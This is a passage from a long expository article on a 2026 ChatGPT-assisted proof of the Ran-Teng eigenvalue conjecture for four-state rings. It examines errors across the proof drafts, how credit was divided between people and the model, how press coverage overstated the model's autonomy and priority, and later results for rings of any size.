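For example, if M is 91° and u₄ is 85°, u₁ is about 91.7°, which is too large, although Version A's bound would put it below 89.7°. For this M, the list belongs to P only when u₄ exceeds 87°, and in general u₄ must exceed 2π − 3M. The interval from 2π − 3M to M has length 4(M − π/2), which tends to 0 as M approaches π/2.

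Verbeken and colleagues call this the first correctness-critical bug, and it was caught in the reviews in both Transcript 3 and Transcript 6. Restricting the argument to values of u₄ close to M repairs the proof without weakening the lemma, which depends only on what happens as u₄ approaches M.

The repair first appears in Version C, not in Version B as stated in the paper. Version C places the limit of u₁ strictly between m and M. This is slightly wrong when 3m + M = 2π and the limit equals m, but the error is harmless because u₁ itself stays above m.

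Version D introduces a new error in another attempt at a bound that holds for every u₄. It derives (2π − m)/3 < M from M > π/2 and m > 0, but these two conditions don't imply it. At λ = 0.9 + i, for example, m is about 48° and M about 95.7°, so the left side is about 104° and the bound fails. That point lies outside the spectral region, however. Version D applies the lemma only where a + b < 1, and there M is more than 135°, so the bound holds.

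The May paper returns to values near M in a lemma. It attributes both limits on u₁ to the condition 3m + M ≤ 2π, but the upper limit needs M > π/2. The lemma is false without M > π/2. For 2 + i, for example, 3m + M is about 125°, so the condition holds, but P is empty. The theorem is again unaffected because the May paper's proof never uses the lemma.

### Endpoints

The target theorem that the team gave ChatGPT allowed holding probabilities of 1, but the first step of the drafts' proof fails in that case when λ is nonreal. If a state has holding probability α = 1, its row of the eigenvector equation is (λ − 1)v = 0. The eigenvector's entry v for that state is therefore zero, and the proof can't divide by it. Versions A to D exclude the value 1.

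All four drafts and the May paper still use the old range in one place. They describe the right boundary as 1 − x + ix for x from 0 to 1, realized by setting four holding probabilities to 1 − x. At x = 0 these would all be 1, which the definition forbids. The boundary point 1 is still correct, because 1 is an eigenvalue of every row-stochastic matrix. Verbeken and Ginis state explicitly that the identity matrix is outside the family but that the eigenvalue 1 occurs anyway.

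### Signs and skipped algebra in Lemma 4

Lemma 4, which states that G ≤ 0 implies the tight regime, took a disproportionate share of the iteration time, according to Verbeken and colleagues. They wrote out a fully expanded proof in numbered steps and, in Transcript 5, asked ChatGPT to check it for hidden sign and branch errors without changing its structure. ChatGPT largely confirmed the argument but found several conditions that earlier drafts had left unstated.

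Two of these errors invalidate steps at λ = 0.5 + 0.2i. The proof replaces 3m + M > 2π with tan 3m > b/(1 − a), which is valid if 3m lies between 180° and 270°. Here 3m is about 65.4°, and the tangent inequality holds (about 2.18 against 0.4) although 3m + M is only 223.6°, less than 360°. The proof then multiplies out the denominators to get N > 0. But the denominator contains 3b² − a², which is negative here, so N is −0.29 even though the tangent inequality holds.

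The lemma's proof first shows that b² is greater than 3a², which rules out this point.

Squaring an inequality also needs care, because it can reverse the inequality when one side is negative. For example, −3 < 2, but 9 > 4. Lemma 4 squares an inequality twice, and Versions A and B do so without checking signs. Version D checks that the left side of the first inequality is positive but asserts this without proof for the second. The first left side, 1 − 2a − 8a², factors as (1 − 4a)(1 + 2a), which is positive for a between 0 and 1/4. The second, 1 − 6a + 16a³, is positive for 0 < a ≤ 1/6, because 1 − 6a is not negative and 16a³ is positive.

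The team added these conditions as separate lines and put the steps in a fixed order: check the sign, transform the expression, then square or multiply out. In their account, this stopped later rewrites from reintroducing the errors. The protection didn't last into the May paper, which squares without the checks again. (A person probably did some of that rewriting. The proof contains the phrase "we become b² > 3a²", which looks like a slip from the Dutch *bekomen*, "to obtain".)

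The review also did not correct a harmless omission. Version D, like the May paper, requires a < 1/6 and so omits the rightmost point of the curve. The February paper's summary correctly allows a = 1/6.

Versions A and B state the factorization of |λ|⁶ − N without deriving it. ChatGPT confirmed it in Transcript 5, and Version D works it out. This omission is relatively harmless because a reader can multiply out the factors. Omitting the calculation behind an inequality is riskier, especially for one as tight as the last step of Lemma 4, where Version C skips the calculation. The squared sides of that inequality differ by 256a⁶, which is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at a = 0.01, so the two sides would look identical on a plot.

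### A narrow but expensive bottleneck

Verbeken and colleagues call the bottleneck "narrow but expensive" because most of the time went into a few steps where one wrong sign could invalidate the proof. The record supports "narrow" better than "expensive". One of the seven threads deals specifically with Lemma 4, and the team wrote a separate draft for it, but the paper doesn't give the hours spent or the number of attempts. Even complete timestamps would leave out time spent reading away from the screen.

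Version A already has the correct main formulas of Lemma 4, including the decisive 256a⁶. Apart from the omitted point at a = 1/6, the later checking confirmed the argument without changing its conclusion. The checking was still necessary, because nobody could know that the formulas were right without it. Counting errors would therefore badly underestimate the work involved. The reversed inequality in Lemma 2 was a real mistake but took only a sentence or two to repair, while Lemma 4 needed pages even though it was nearly correct from the start.

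Some of the work was avoidable, because the polar form of G and the factorization the team already had make both squarings unnecessary. Verbeken and Ginis do not need Lemma 4, because their membership test keeps the condition on the angles. For four rooms, the test accepts a point above the real axis if M is at least 135°, m is at most 90°, and either 3m + M ≤ 2π or G ≥ 0. Lemma 4 allows this last condition to be reduced to G ≥ 0 alone, the form in which Ran and Teng had put the question.

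So the bottleneck depended partly on the chosen route. The team had asked ChatGPT to find mistakes in a long calculation, which it did well. Asking for a shorter calculation might have saved more work, but there is no record that the team tried this.

### The texts side by side

Step by step, the four drafts and the May paper compare as follows:

| Step | Versions A and B | Version C | Version D | May paper |
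|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Angles and moving probabilities** | Correct | Wrong arctangent | Wrong arctangent | Wrong arctangent |
| **Convexity of F** | Result only | Full calculation | First derivative and result | Result only |
| **Lemma 2, upper limit on u₁** | Reversed inequality | True near M, no reason given | Bound not true in general | True near M, reason incomplete |
| **Lemma 3, running totals** | First only | First only | All | All |
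| **Lemma 4, signs before squaring** | Unchecked | Calculation omitted | Considered | Unchecked |
| **Factorization with G** | Result only | Result only | Worked out | Result only |
| **Converse for interior points** | Sign change of Ψ | Sign change of Ψ | Sign change of Ψ | Slowing down a boundary chain |

No single text has the best version of every step. A careful reader could assemble a complete proof by taking the angles from Version A, the convexity calculation from Version C, Lemmas 3 and 4 from Version D and the converse from the May paper, then filling in small points such as a = 1/6.

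As the last row shows, Section 8 of the May paper replaces the drafts' argument for the converse, though the paper's road map still describes the old one. Such editorial slips are common in preprints, but this one and the arctangent error suggest that the checking focused more on whether the theorem was true than on whether every sentence was accurate.

### Who checked the proof

According to the author contributions in the February paper, Verbeken constructed the proof with ChatGPT, and Verbeken, Vagenende and Guerry reviewed and validated the final version. Vagenende and Guerry had both worked on eigenvalue regions before. They were also co-authors, so the review was internal. The paper names no outside referee.

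The three specialists who approved the proof were right that the theorem holds, but their review was less reliable on details. The clearest example is an arctangent formula that went into the May paper with a kind of error two ChatGPT sessions had already flagged. Specialists can easily miss this error because they know which angle is intended.

The best further evidence is the September paper by Verbeken and Ginis, which proves the result for every number of rooms from three up, including four. It handles the angles correctly, finds the maximum without majorization and doesn't rely on Karpelevich's theorem. Verbeken and Ginis say they developed the general argument independently but owe a great deal to the four-room paper. Since Verbeken worked on both papers and the central idea is the same, the second proof isn't an independent check of the first. On 13 September 2026 they still cited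 the May paper as a preprint.

### Why there was no Lean proof

Verbeken and colleagues did not attempt to formalize the proof. They acknowledge that a proof assistant such as Lean would give a stronger guarantee, with the small reservation that its checking kernel must be correct and that people have found bugs in such kernels. They left formalization out because it would have taken extra engineering and because they wanted to document an ordinary written proof developed in a chat, rather than a script for a computer.

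They name three parts that someone would have had to encode in Lean: the optimization over angles, the convexity and majorization steps, and the algebra with its inequalities. The algebraic identities would be easy, because Lean can verify them automatically. Majorization could be dropped, since the later weighted-average argument needs only the definition of convexity. The hardest parts would probably be a few short sentences about continuity. For instance, the May paper identifies the two ends of the left boundary and assumes without proof that the eigenvalues of one-loop matrices cover everything between them. It also assumes that a line from 1 through any interior point meets that boundary. Both claims are true, but Lean would require a proof of each.

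Lean would have rejected the arctangent formula, Version D's general bound in Lemma 2, the claim that a must be less than 1/6 and the forbidden matrix at the end of the right boundary. It could not have caught the outdated road map, because it doesn't check prose. Someone who knew Ran and Teng's question would still have had to decide whether the theorem should allow holding probabilities of 1, since both versions are true.

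## How much of the proof was the model's own

On 16 March 2026, VUB announced the result under a headline that credited ChatGPT with providing mathematical proofs "autonomously". According to the release, the model could "independently solve a mathematical problem" and had largely developed the structure of the proof "with minimal human intervention". (The English text actually has "the structure of the evidence". The Dutch word *bewijs* means both proof and evidence, so this is probably a translation slip.)

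The researchers had been more careful three weeks earlier, when they wrote in the abstract of the February paper that human experts "remain essential for correctness-critical closure", meaning settling the steps on which the theorem's truth depends. In the May paper they described the model's role as "partial assistance".

The body of the release is closer to the papers than its headline is. It calls people "crucial for the closing verification" and quotes Verbeken as having long suspected that ChatGPT "could help me prove unsolved mathematical problems", which describes the model as an assistant. Algaba adds that human verification becomes the bottleneck once candidate proofs come quickly. Everyone involved agreed that people did the final checking, but the word "minimal" is hard to reconcile with the February paper, because people also contributed a good deal before the model's first useful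 answer.

### Who supplied what

The table follows the account that Verbeken and colleagues give of the division of labour, and adds what earlier mathematicians had already supplied.

| Part of the work | From people | From ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | Ran and Teng's conjecture, chosen by the team | Nothing |
| **Statement to prove** | The strengthened theorem, with an exact region | Nothing |
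| **Right boundary** | Known from Karpelevich, and the matrices that reach it | A short derivation within the drafts |
| **Method** | A pointer to Dmitriev and Dynkin | A strategy adapted to the ring of four |
| **Left boundary** | The conjectured curve and the one-loop matrices | The list (U, m, m, m) as the extreme case |
| **Algebra** | Checks of the decisive steps | Fast expansions and candidate factorizations |
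| **Errors** | Requests for criticism, and decisions about which objections were right | Lists of gaps and missing conditions |
| **Text** | Version control and the final check | Drafts and rewrites |

The row on errors is the least clear-cut, because people and the model shared that work. Verbeken and colleagues credit ChatGPT with reviews that found missing conditions "when prompted appropriately", so a person had to know to ask for a critical review.

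The model's choice of the extreme case looks like a smaller contribution next to what was already known. Ran and Teng had shown that one-loop matrices reach the curve, and these are exactly the matrices in which three of the four angles equal m. Anyone who believed the conjecture could therefore guess where Ψ would be largest before doing any optimization, though the guess still needed a proof.

The other is the factorization |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|² · G. The left side is a polynomial of degree six in a and b, and G has degree four. If the conjecture is true, the sign of the left side should depend on G, so dividing by G is an obvious step, and the quotient is |λ − 1|². Someone who had to discover the boundary from scratch would not have had G to divide by.

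ChatGPT's remaining contribution was more substantial. It adapted a general method to this family of matrices, so that a single convex function F gives both edges of the region. That took several correct choices in a row, and the finished theorem still depends on them. A graduate student who did as much after a hint from a supervisor would normally be a co-author, but nobody would say the student had solved the problem independently.

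The Brussels proof needed a prepared theorem, a named method and several rounds of repair, so "autonomously" would better describe a result that OpenAI announced in May 2026. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a chatbot settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, in response to "a straightforward query".

### Who thought of the angles

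The February paper is not entirely clear about where the most important idea in the proof came from. In Section 3.2, the team describes nudging ChatGPT towards the work of Dmitriev and Dynkin. In Section 3.3, they write that ChatGPT "then proposed" the route through angles. Someone who read only Section 3.3 could easily conclude that the model had found the route itself.

Two other passages suggest that the model contributed less. In their limitations, Verbeken and colleagues list a "known trigonometric reduction" as part of the scaffolding that came with the problem. In the May paper, Vagenende and colleagues trace the substitution of angles to Dmitriev and Dynkin, whose work the team had pointed to. The most natural reading is that people named the method and ChatGPT proposed how to extend it to the new family.

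The model might have found the method without the pointer, since the method is classical and the equation for the eigenvalues suggests it. The published chats can't show whether it would have, because Transcript 1 is a rerun.

The rerun also seems to come from very late in the project. The first eight characters of each shared link look like a hexadecimal time stamp. Read that way, they give 17 February 2026 for Transcripts 1 and 2, four days before the paper appeared, and 29 January for the other five, including the one that produced the final draft. If these dates are right, the team already had a complete proof when it shared the chat that shows the opening move. It could have tested the model's independence then by rerunning the same prompt without the pointer.

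The title of the February paper and the university's release mention only ChatGPT-5.2, but the contribution statement also names ChatGPT-5.1. Some of the ideas credited to ChatGPT-5.2 may have first come up in chats with ChatGPT-5.1.

Section 4.1 of the paper also credits the theorem to the model, although by the team's account people had written out the full statement before they asked for a strategy. The credit makes sense only if "theorem" means the proof.

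### Two readings of originality

In the release, Ginis addressed the common belief that AI systems' creativity is limited to reformulating their training data. "Glad we can dispel that misconception with our work as well," he said. But according to the February paper's section on limitations, the proof stayed within a classical template, and the model's main contribution was assembling and adapting that template "rather than introducing a fundamentally new method".

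The case for Ginis's view is fairly simple. The conjecture was open, so as far as anyone knows, the model had no proof to memorize. Yet ChatGPT produced drafts with the right structure and nearly all the right formulas, and the theorem turned out to be true. A system that could only reword what it had read should not have been able to do this. The tools were old, but that is not a strong objection. Most published mathematics applies known methods to new cases, and people do not usually call that reformulation when a mathematician does it.

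There is also a good case that the proof shows a limitation of the model. Every tool in it is standard, and the combination is close to what Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito had done for continuous-time chains, in work that may have been in the training data. More importantly, choosing the right template is often the creative part of a proof, and here a person chose it. Someone who thinks language models can fill in a known pattern but can't find the right one could accept everything in the February paper without changing their mind.

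The two readings are compatible once "reformulation" is clearly defined. The case refutes the narrow claim that a model can't produce a correct argument it has never seen. It is weak evidence against the broader claim that models can't find an approach specialists have missed, because the specialists supplied the approach.

Other results gave better evidence on the broader claim. Two months before the release, the Rényi Institute (2026) reported that ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and Pro had fully solved two of Paul Erdős's problems, numbers 205 and 652, for which nobody had found even a partial solution in the literature. In April, Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists, as Nature reported. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Terence Tao explained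 that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with much the same moves, whereas the model used a formula well known in neighbouring fields that nobody had thought to apply there.

Price's case is almost the reverse of the Brussels one. The model found the approach without an expert telling it which method to use, but people had to rework its proof before others could trust it. Another mathematician told Scientific American that the raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out the intended argument.

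By November 2026 the old belief was hard to defend in any form. After Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's models, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a blog post about the news with the sarcastic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). He was mocking "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for language models that dates from 2021. Ginis was right about the misconception, though the ring of four rooms was not the strongest argument against it.

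Ann Dooms, a professor of mathematics at the same university, argues in an article published by VUB that people have a special role because they pose new questions and understand why a proof works, while AI can combine existing knowledge and generate proofs very quickly. This describes the Brussels project well, where the prompt included the formula for the boundary, but there was already an exception in physics. In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) described work on gluon amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how certain particles scatter. People set up the problem and worked out the first cases. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the results, noticed a pattern and conjectured a general formula, which another version of GPT-5.2 proved after about 12 hours of reasoning.

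### What one scaffolded problem can show

The published drafts make it hard to dispute that a specialist with an ordinary subscription could get from an open conjecture to a proof by arguing with a chatbot, and one success is enough to show that this is possible.

The team reported only one problem, so the result doesn't show how often the procedure works. The problem was in the team's own field, with a known answer to aim for and a known method to try. If the same procedure failed on nine out of ten comparable conjectures, it would still be useful, but "ChatGPT can provide mathematical proofs" would be a strange description of it.

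It is also unclear from this case which parts of the scaffolding mattered. Researchers could test this by removing the pointer to Dmitriev and Dynkin, the formula for G, and the instruction to prove an exact region rather than a containment, one at a time. Each version would need several runs because the model's answers vary. A comparison with people would also help. The conjecture was only about two years old, so the fact that it was still open is little evidence of how hard it was. A specialist with the same pointer and a free week might also have proved it.

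The First Proof test, which mathematicians set up in 2026, avoids some of these problems. Nature reported that ten researchers from different fields each contributed a question they had solved but not yet published, so the organizers knew that answers existed but the models could not have seen them. Because the set of questions was fixed, failures counted too. Such a test is better evidence of what models can do by themselves, though the Brussels transcripts show much more about how a mathematician might work with one.

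### How the papers recorded the credit

In an editorial about students, Renee Hoekzema, a mathematician at VU Amsterdam and editor-in-chief of the Dutch journal *Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde*, had asked who has the idea when a student reaches a good one with the help of AI. Hoekzema (2025) also asked whether the creativity lies in the prompt, in the selection of the output, or in working it into something new.

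According to the February paper's contribution statement, all five authors conceived the study, and Verbeken "co-constructed the proof with the assistance of" the two ChatGPT models. The statement names no other person who constructed the proof, so the "co-" has no obvious partner except the models, yet the same phrase describes them as assistants. ChatGPT is not an author of either paper. Algaba and Verbeken drafted the February manuscript, and the statement credits Ginis only with the shared work of conceiving the study and revising the manuscript.

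The February paper lists its authors as Verbeken, Vagenende, Guerry, Algaba and Ginis, and the May paper lists Vagenende, Verbeken, Algaba and Guerry. Verbeken, who had developed the proof with ChatGPT, is now second, and Ginis, who spoke about its originality in the press release, is no longer an author. The May order isn't alphabetical, so it presumably means something, but the paper has no contribution statement to explain it. The most likely reason for the changes is that the two papers report different work. The first is a study of AI, and the second is a paper in matrix theory that somebody had to rewrite for specialists.

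The rewriting also changed the mathematics. The star-convexity argument for interior points is in none of the drafts. It probably came from the team, since Guerry co-wrote a 2025 paper on the star-convexity of eigenvalue regions (cited in *Spectra of stochastic matrices with a Toeplitz interior*, a later paper with Ginis from 2026). The rest of the May proof follows the drafts closely.

"Partial assistance" is accurate, but it understates the model's part about as much as "autonomously" overstates it. Vagenende and colleagues add that they mention the assistance "only as a disclosure", and refer readers to the February paper for the details. The name ChatGPT appears only in their bibliography, in that paper's title. A mathematician who skips the bibliography would learn that a language model had helped, but not that it had drafted most of the argument. In their later paper on rings of any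 size, Verbeken and Ginis name the models and list the tasks they used them for.

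## Press coverage and the claim to be first

The proof got little press coverage, and most of the articles reworked the university's release. None shows signs of original reporting, and none quotes Ran, Teng or any other mathematician outside the team. The Flemish broadcaster VRT and The Brussels Times seem not to have covered it.

### From the preprint to the press

Algaba submitted the paper by Verbeken and colleagues to the preprint server arXiv on 21 February 2026, and arXiv listed it under artificial intelligence and machine learning, not mathematics. The first coverage came from sites that summarize new AI papers. *ChatGPT-5.2 Proves Mathematical Conjecture in Groundbreaking 'Vibe-Proving' Case Study* (Smith, 2026) appeared on gentic.news on 24 February with an "AI-Generated" label. Another site posted a 196-word summary of the paper by Verbeken and colleagues the same day.

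The AI-generated article has an excited tone, but it gets the subject right. It names Conjecture 20 and the family of matrices, explains that the question is where their eigenvalues can lie, and describes the work as a collaboration. None of the later articles mentions matrices or eigenvalues.

The press release doesn't explain the conjecture, which is probably why the coverage doesn't either. VUB published the release on 16 March at 13:30, with press officer Frans Steenhoudt as its author. It explains in several sentences what a conjecture is, but the only clue to this one's subject is the phrase "Spectral Region" in the paper's title. Phys.org ran the text the same day under Steenhoudt's name. An aggregator's record gives the Phys.org headline as *ChatGPT can provide original mathematical proofs, researchers show*. It drops the university's word "autonomously", making it the only headline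 that became more cautious as the story spread.

A week later, on 23 March, NixAPI, a company that resells access to language models, published *ChatGPT-5.2 Achieves Mathematical Proof Breakthrough* (2026). According to this post, the model completes proofs "without human guidance". The post also attributes to the Brussels paper a finding that the model struggles with unfamiliar symbols, which a study of one problem could hardly have established. For its own tests, the company asked ChatGPT to prove two results whose proofs appear in many textbooks, that there are infinitely many primes and that √2 is irrational.

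The Jordanian broadcaster Roya followed on 31 March with *ChatGPT Solves Previously Unproven Geometry Problem* (Roya News, 2026), which misspelled Teng as "Ting". Three more articles have no clear date. One appeared on SciTechDaily, an American science news site. The French site Techno-Science published *A first*, by Adrien, which also came out in French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. The Mainstream, an Indian technology and business site, published *ChatGPT generates original proof for unproven Geometry problem in breakthrough study*.

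### How three statements changed

The table follows what each text has on priority, on the subject and on who solved the problem.

| Text | Date (2026) | Priority | Subject | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbeken and colleagues | 21 February | "early evidence" | Matrices | Model, with experts "essential" |
| Smith | 24 February | "first comprehensive case study" | Matrices | A collaboration |
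| VUB | 16 March | "one of the first" | Not given | ChatGPT, "independently" |
| NixAPI | 23 March | "for the First Time" | Not given | ChatGPT, "without human guidance" |
| Roya News | 31 March | "first evidence" | Geometry | ChatGPT, "independently" |
| SciTechDaily | No date | "one of the first" | Not given in the text | ChatGPT, "on its own" |
| Adrien | No date | "A first" | Not given | ChatGPT, "autonomously" |
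| The Mainstream | No date | No claim | Geometry | ChatGPT, with "limited human input" |

The university introduced the phrase "one of the first". The abstract of the February paper does not claim priority. In the university's release, the phrase appears in a quotation with no named speaker, which Steenhoudt introduces as coming from "the short description". SciTechDaily attributed the phrase to the researchers, but the web address of its article contains "for the first time" and "in geometry", so its headline probably did too.

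SciTechDaily may well be where the geometry came from. Its article, Roya's and Adrien's all describe vibe-proving with the words "organize and explore complex theoretical ideas", which are not in the release. Roya's writers also loosely reworded what Verbeken and Algaba had said, while keeping the quotation marks. SciTechDaily has the original wording of both quotations, so its writers can't have worked from Roya's article alone. The simplest explanation is that SciTechDaily published first, some time before 31 March, and the others copied from it. (A common source that has since dropped out of sight would also fit.)

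The Ran–Teng conjecture is about eigenvalues and appeared in a linear algebra journal, so a reader looking for a famous unsolved geometry problem by Ran and Teng would not have found one. Geometry is still an understandable guess for someone who had seen only the words "Spectral Region". The answer to Ran and Teng's question is a region in the plane, and the proof works with angles.

The claim that ChatGPT had solved the problem by itself was already in the headline of the university's release before the press covered the result. In the line directly below, VUB instead credited the lab with solving the conjecture using a commercial language model. That was a better summary, but none of the later headlines used it.

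### Earlier proofs with ChatGPT

The claim that this had happened "for the first time" was wrong by at least four months. On 21 October 2025, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced on X that ChatGPT had helped settle a long-standing open question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) contains the proof.

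Nesterov's method, which dates from 1983, finds the lowest value of a function. Plain gradient descent repeatedly steps downhill, and Nesterov's version adds momentum from earlier steps, which makes it much faster. Mathematicians knew that the values it reaches approach the minimum. But when many points share that minimum, nobody had proved that the method settles on one of them rather than drifting among them forever.

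Ryu began with a simplified version in which a point X moves continuously in time t, with velocity X′. Let f\* be the minimum of f. For any lowest point z, the quantity

E(z) = t²(f(X) − f\*) + ½|tX′ + 2(X − z)|²

never increases as time passes and never falls below 0, so it approaches a limit. Now suppose X keeps coming back close to two different lowest points, z₁ and z₂. Subtracting E(z₂) from E(z₁) cancels the terms with f and with the square of the velocity. If D is the squared distance from X to z₁ minus the squared distance from X to z₂, what remains is

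tD′ + 2D = E(z₁) − E(z₂).

The right side approaches a limit, and solving the equation shows that D must approach one too. But D is close to −|z₁ − z₂|² whenever X is near z₁, and close to +|z₁ − z₂|² whenever X is near z₂. So D can converge only if z₁ and z₂ are the same point.

This proof is shorter than the Brussels one and came about in a similar way. Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of the arguments they got from GPT-5 Pro were wrong. They picked out the useful ideas and asked the model to develop them. The work took about twelve hours over three days, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025). Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with producing the final argument, whereas OpenAI says it suggested key steps but couldn't combine them into a complete proof.

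After the announcement, Jang and Ryu found that GPT-5 Pro could prove the continuous version from a single prompt that James R. Lee had sent them. It succeeded on the third try. The prompt ended by suggesting that the model consider pairs of possible limit points, a hint they call "quite mild". Considering such pairs is a standard way to prove that a limit is unique, but it also leads directly to the subtraction that the proof depends on.

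An earlier version of their paper also contained errors. It included partial results for a related case, in which the friction on the moving point is weaker. Those results relied on an AI-generated argument that they had not checked carefully enough and that turned out to be invalid.

Ryu wasn't clearly first either. Five days before the first post on X, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) reported a proof by ChatGPT in which some instances of GPT-5 wrote arguments and others verified them. This is close to the Brussels team's loop of generating, refereeing and repairing. Jang and Ryu say only that their work had drawn attention as "one of the earliest instances" of an AI-assisted proof of this kind.

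*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) had appeared by 20 November. It includes four new mathematical results, on Erdős problems, online algorithms (which must decide before they have seen all their input), the number of small patterns inside trees, and dynamic networks. Half of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI and so had an interest in the outcome, but the group checked the proofs and published transcripts where they could. The paper also cites seven related accounts from the preceding months.

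One of their examples fits the wording of the VUB release better than the Brussels proof does. On 20 August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro a paper about gradient descent and asked it to improve the main theorem. The theorem guaranteed a certain regular behaviour for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. After about 17 minutes, the model returned a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L. A later version of the paper had already reached the best possible value, 1.75/L, so this wasn't a new theorem. But the model's proof was quite different from the paper's and took one prompt.

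The Brussels proof was not the first under any reasonable definition. If the achievement is that a commercial model can "independently develop original mathematical proofs", Bubeck's experiment came six months earlier. Requiring a new theorem excludes that experiment but not Ryu's earlier result. A strict reading of "independently" might exclude Ryu's result, but it would also exclude the Brussels proof, because the model was given a prepared theorem and a named method.

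### The Erdős problems

Further early cases came from Paul Erdős's open problems, which also showed why such claims need checking. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The New York Times reporter Metz recounts in *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* that mathematicians quickly pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and that Weil deleted the post.

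Genuine solutions followed within months. Late in 2025 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began putting randomly chosen Erdős problems to a free version of ChatGPT, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. An AI researcher then gave each of them a Pro subscription. Early in 2026 they used GPT-5 to solve a problem that had been open, nudging it when its proof missed what they wanted, and had Harmonic's system Aristotle verify the answer. Some experts told Metz that the solution was not very different from earlier human work. (One could object to the Brussels proof on the same grounds, given how much it owes to Dmitriev and Dynkin.)

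The closest precedent involves the same model. By late January, about a month before the Brussels preprint, ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and Pro had fully solved two Erdős problems and Pro had solved three more, as the Rényi Institute reported from a database that Terence Tao keeps. "One of the first" is therefore fair if it means the first half-year or so of such results, but misleading if it suggests that only two or three teams had earlier results of this kind.

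### What was unusual about the Brussels case

Verbeken and colleagues had made a more modest claim that was easier to defend. In their abstract, they point to a lack of evidence on "workflows accessible to individual researchers" and offer an "auditable case study". Neither accessibility nor auditability was new by itself. Barreto and Price had started with a free model, and Bubeck and colleagues had published transcripts. Ryu had shared chat logs in October, and his paper with Jang prints the later one-prompt chat in full.

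Still, the Brussels work was unusual in combining an ordinary subscription with a published record of seven chats and four successive drafts, in which readers can see errors appear, disappear and sometimes return. None of the earlier accounts described here offers that for a single proof. The record may not last, however, because the team printed the drafts but only linked to the chats. Jang and Ryu warn that they can't guarantee how long their own shared ChatGPT link will work, which is a good reason to print a chat as well as link to it.

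### The missing specialists

No outside specialist, including Ran and Teng, seems to have commented publicly on the proof. This doesn't suggest that they doubt it, since the conjecture was two years old and came from the closing remarks of a paper on smaller matrices, and mathematicians who follow only the mathematics listings would have missed the preprint. Ryu's question, by contrast, was decades old and concerned a widely used method. Three days after the first post on X, Radu Boţ, Jalal Fadili and Dang-Khoa Nguyen sent Ryu a manuscript that built on his work.

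Press coverage of the Brussels proof did not say how hard the conjecture was or who had wanted it settled. Reporters could have asked a specialist. Scientific American and the New York Times both consulted Tao about the Erdős problems, and told their readers how new the arguments were.

In the comments under SciTechDaily's article, one reader complained that it never explained what the proof was about. Another asked how seven chat sessions and four versions could count as solving a problem alone. A third cited the Plato dialogue in which well-chosen questions lead an uneducated slave boy to a correct answer, and doubted that the boy or the AI would have got there without someone asking the questions.

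## Later theorems and the later course of vibe-proving

Verbeken and Ginis posted their theorem for rings of any size in June 2026, about a month after the May paper, and revised it in September. The angle method carries over almost unchanged, except that the n angles for a ring of n rooms add up to 2πk for some whole number k, which can be more than one full turn.

Here k is the number of times the entries of the eigenvector circle the origin on one trip around the ring. Every angle is less than half a turn, so k can be any positive whole number less than n/2. For four rooms k can only be 1, while a ring of five has two branches and a ring of seven has three.

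Each branch has a straight edge and a curved edge, as in the ring of four. The straight edge joins 1 to the root of unity at k/n of a full turn and comes from chains with n equal holding probabilities. The curved edge runs from that root to 0 and comes from the one-loop matrices. The branches overlap, so most of the new work is finding which edges are on the outside.

Verbeken and Ginis do this by looking along rays from the point 1. On any ray, each branch that reaches it covers a segment starting at 1, and the branch with the largest k extends furthest. The boundary of the whole region therefore follows the curve of one branch until it meets the ray on which the next branch begins. There it turns outwards along the ray to the next root of unity, and the pattern repeats.

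For five rooms, the upper boundary runs straight from 1 to 0.309 + 0.951i, then follows a one-loop curve inwards to about 0.217 + 0.254i. From there it runs straight out to −0.809 + 0.588i and follows a second one-loop curve to 0. Both straight segments follow from Jensen's inequality rather than Karpelevich's theorem, whose boundary equations get more complicated as n grows.

The theorem also determines how many rooms a one-way ring needs to have the eigenvalue 0.05 + 0.6i, which the ring of four left open. For a ring of n rooms, let k be n(M/π − ½) rounded down. If k is 0, the point is not an eigenvalue. Otherwise, it is an eigenvalue exactly when m ≤ 2πk/n and either M ≤ 2πk − (n − 1)m or a polynomial that generalizes G is at least 0. For 0.05 + 0.6i, m is 85.2° and M is 147.7°.

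| Rooms | k | 2πk/n | Can the ring have the eigenvalue 0.05 + 0.6i? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | – | No, no branch reaches this ray |
| 4 | 1 | 90° | No, G is negative |
| 5 | 1 | 72° | No, m is too large |
| 6 | 1 | 60° | No, m is too large |
| 7 | 2 | 102.9° | Yes |

In one suitable ring of seven rooms, the visitor stays put with probability about 0.898 in one room and about 0.112 in each of the other six. One angle is 144.7° and the other six are 95.9° each, and together they make two full turns.

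### How n = 4 returns G

A one-loop matrix on n rooms has the eigenvalue λ when (λⁿ − 1)/(λⁿ⁻¹ − 1) is a real number α in the permitted range. The fraction is real when the product of λⁿ − 1 and the complex conjugate of λⁿ⁻¹ − 1 has imaginary part zero. Verbeken and Ginis divide this imaginary part by b|λ − 1|², which leaves a polynomial of degree 2n − 4 in a and b.

For n = 4, cancelling |λ − 1|² leaves the imaginary part of 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ times the conjugate of 1 + λ + λ². The first three terms of the longer sum contribute only a real number, so just λ³ matters. With R = a² + b², the result is

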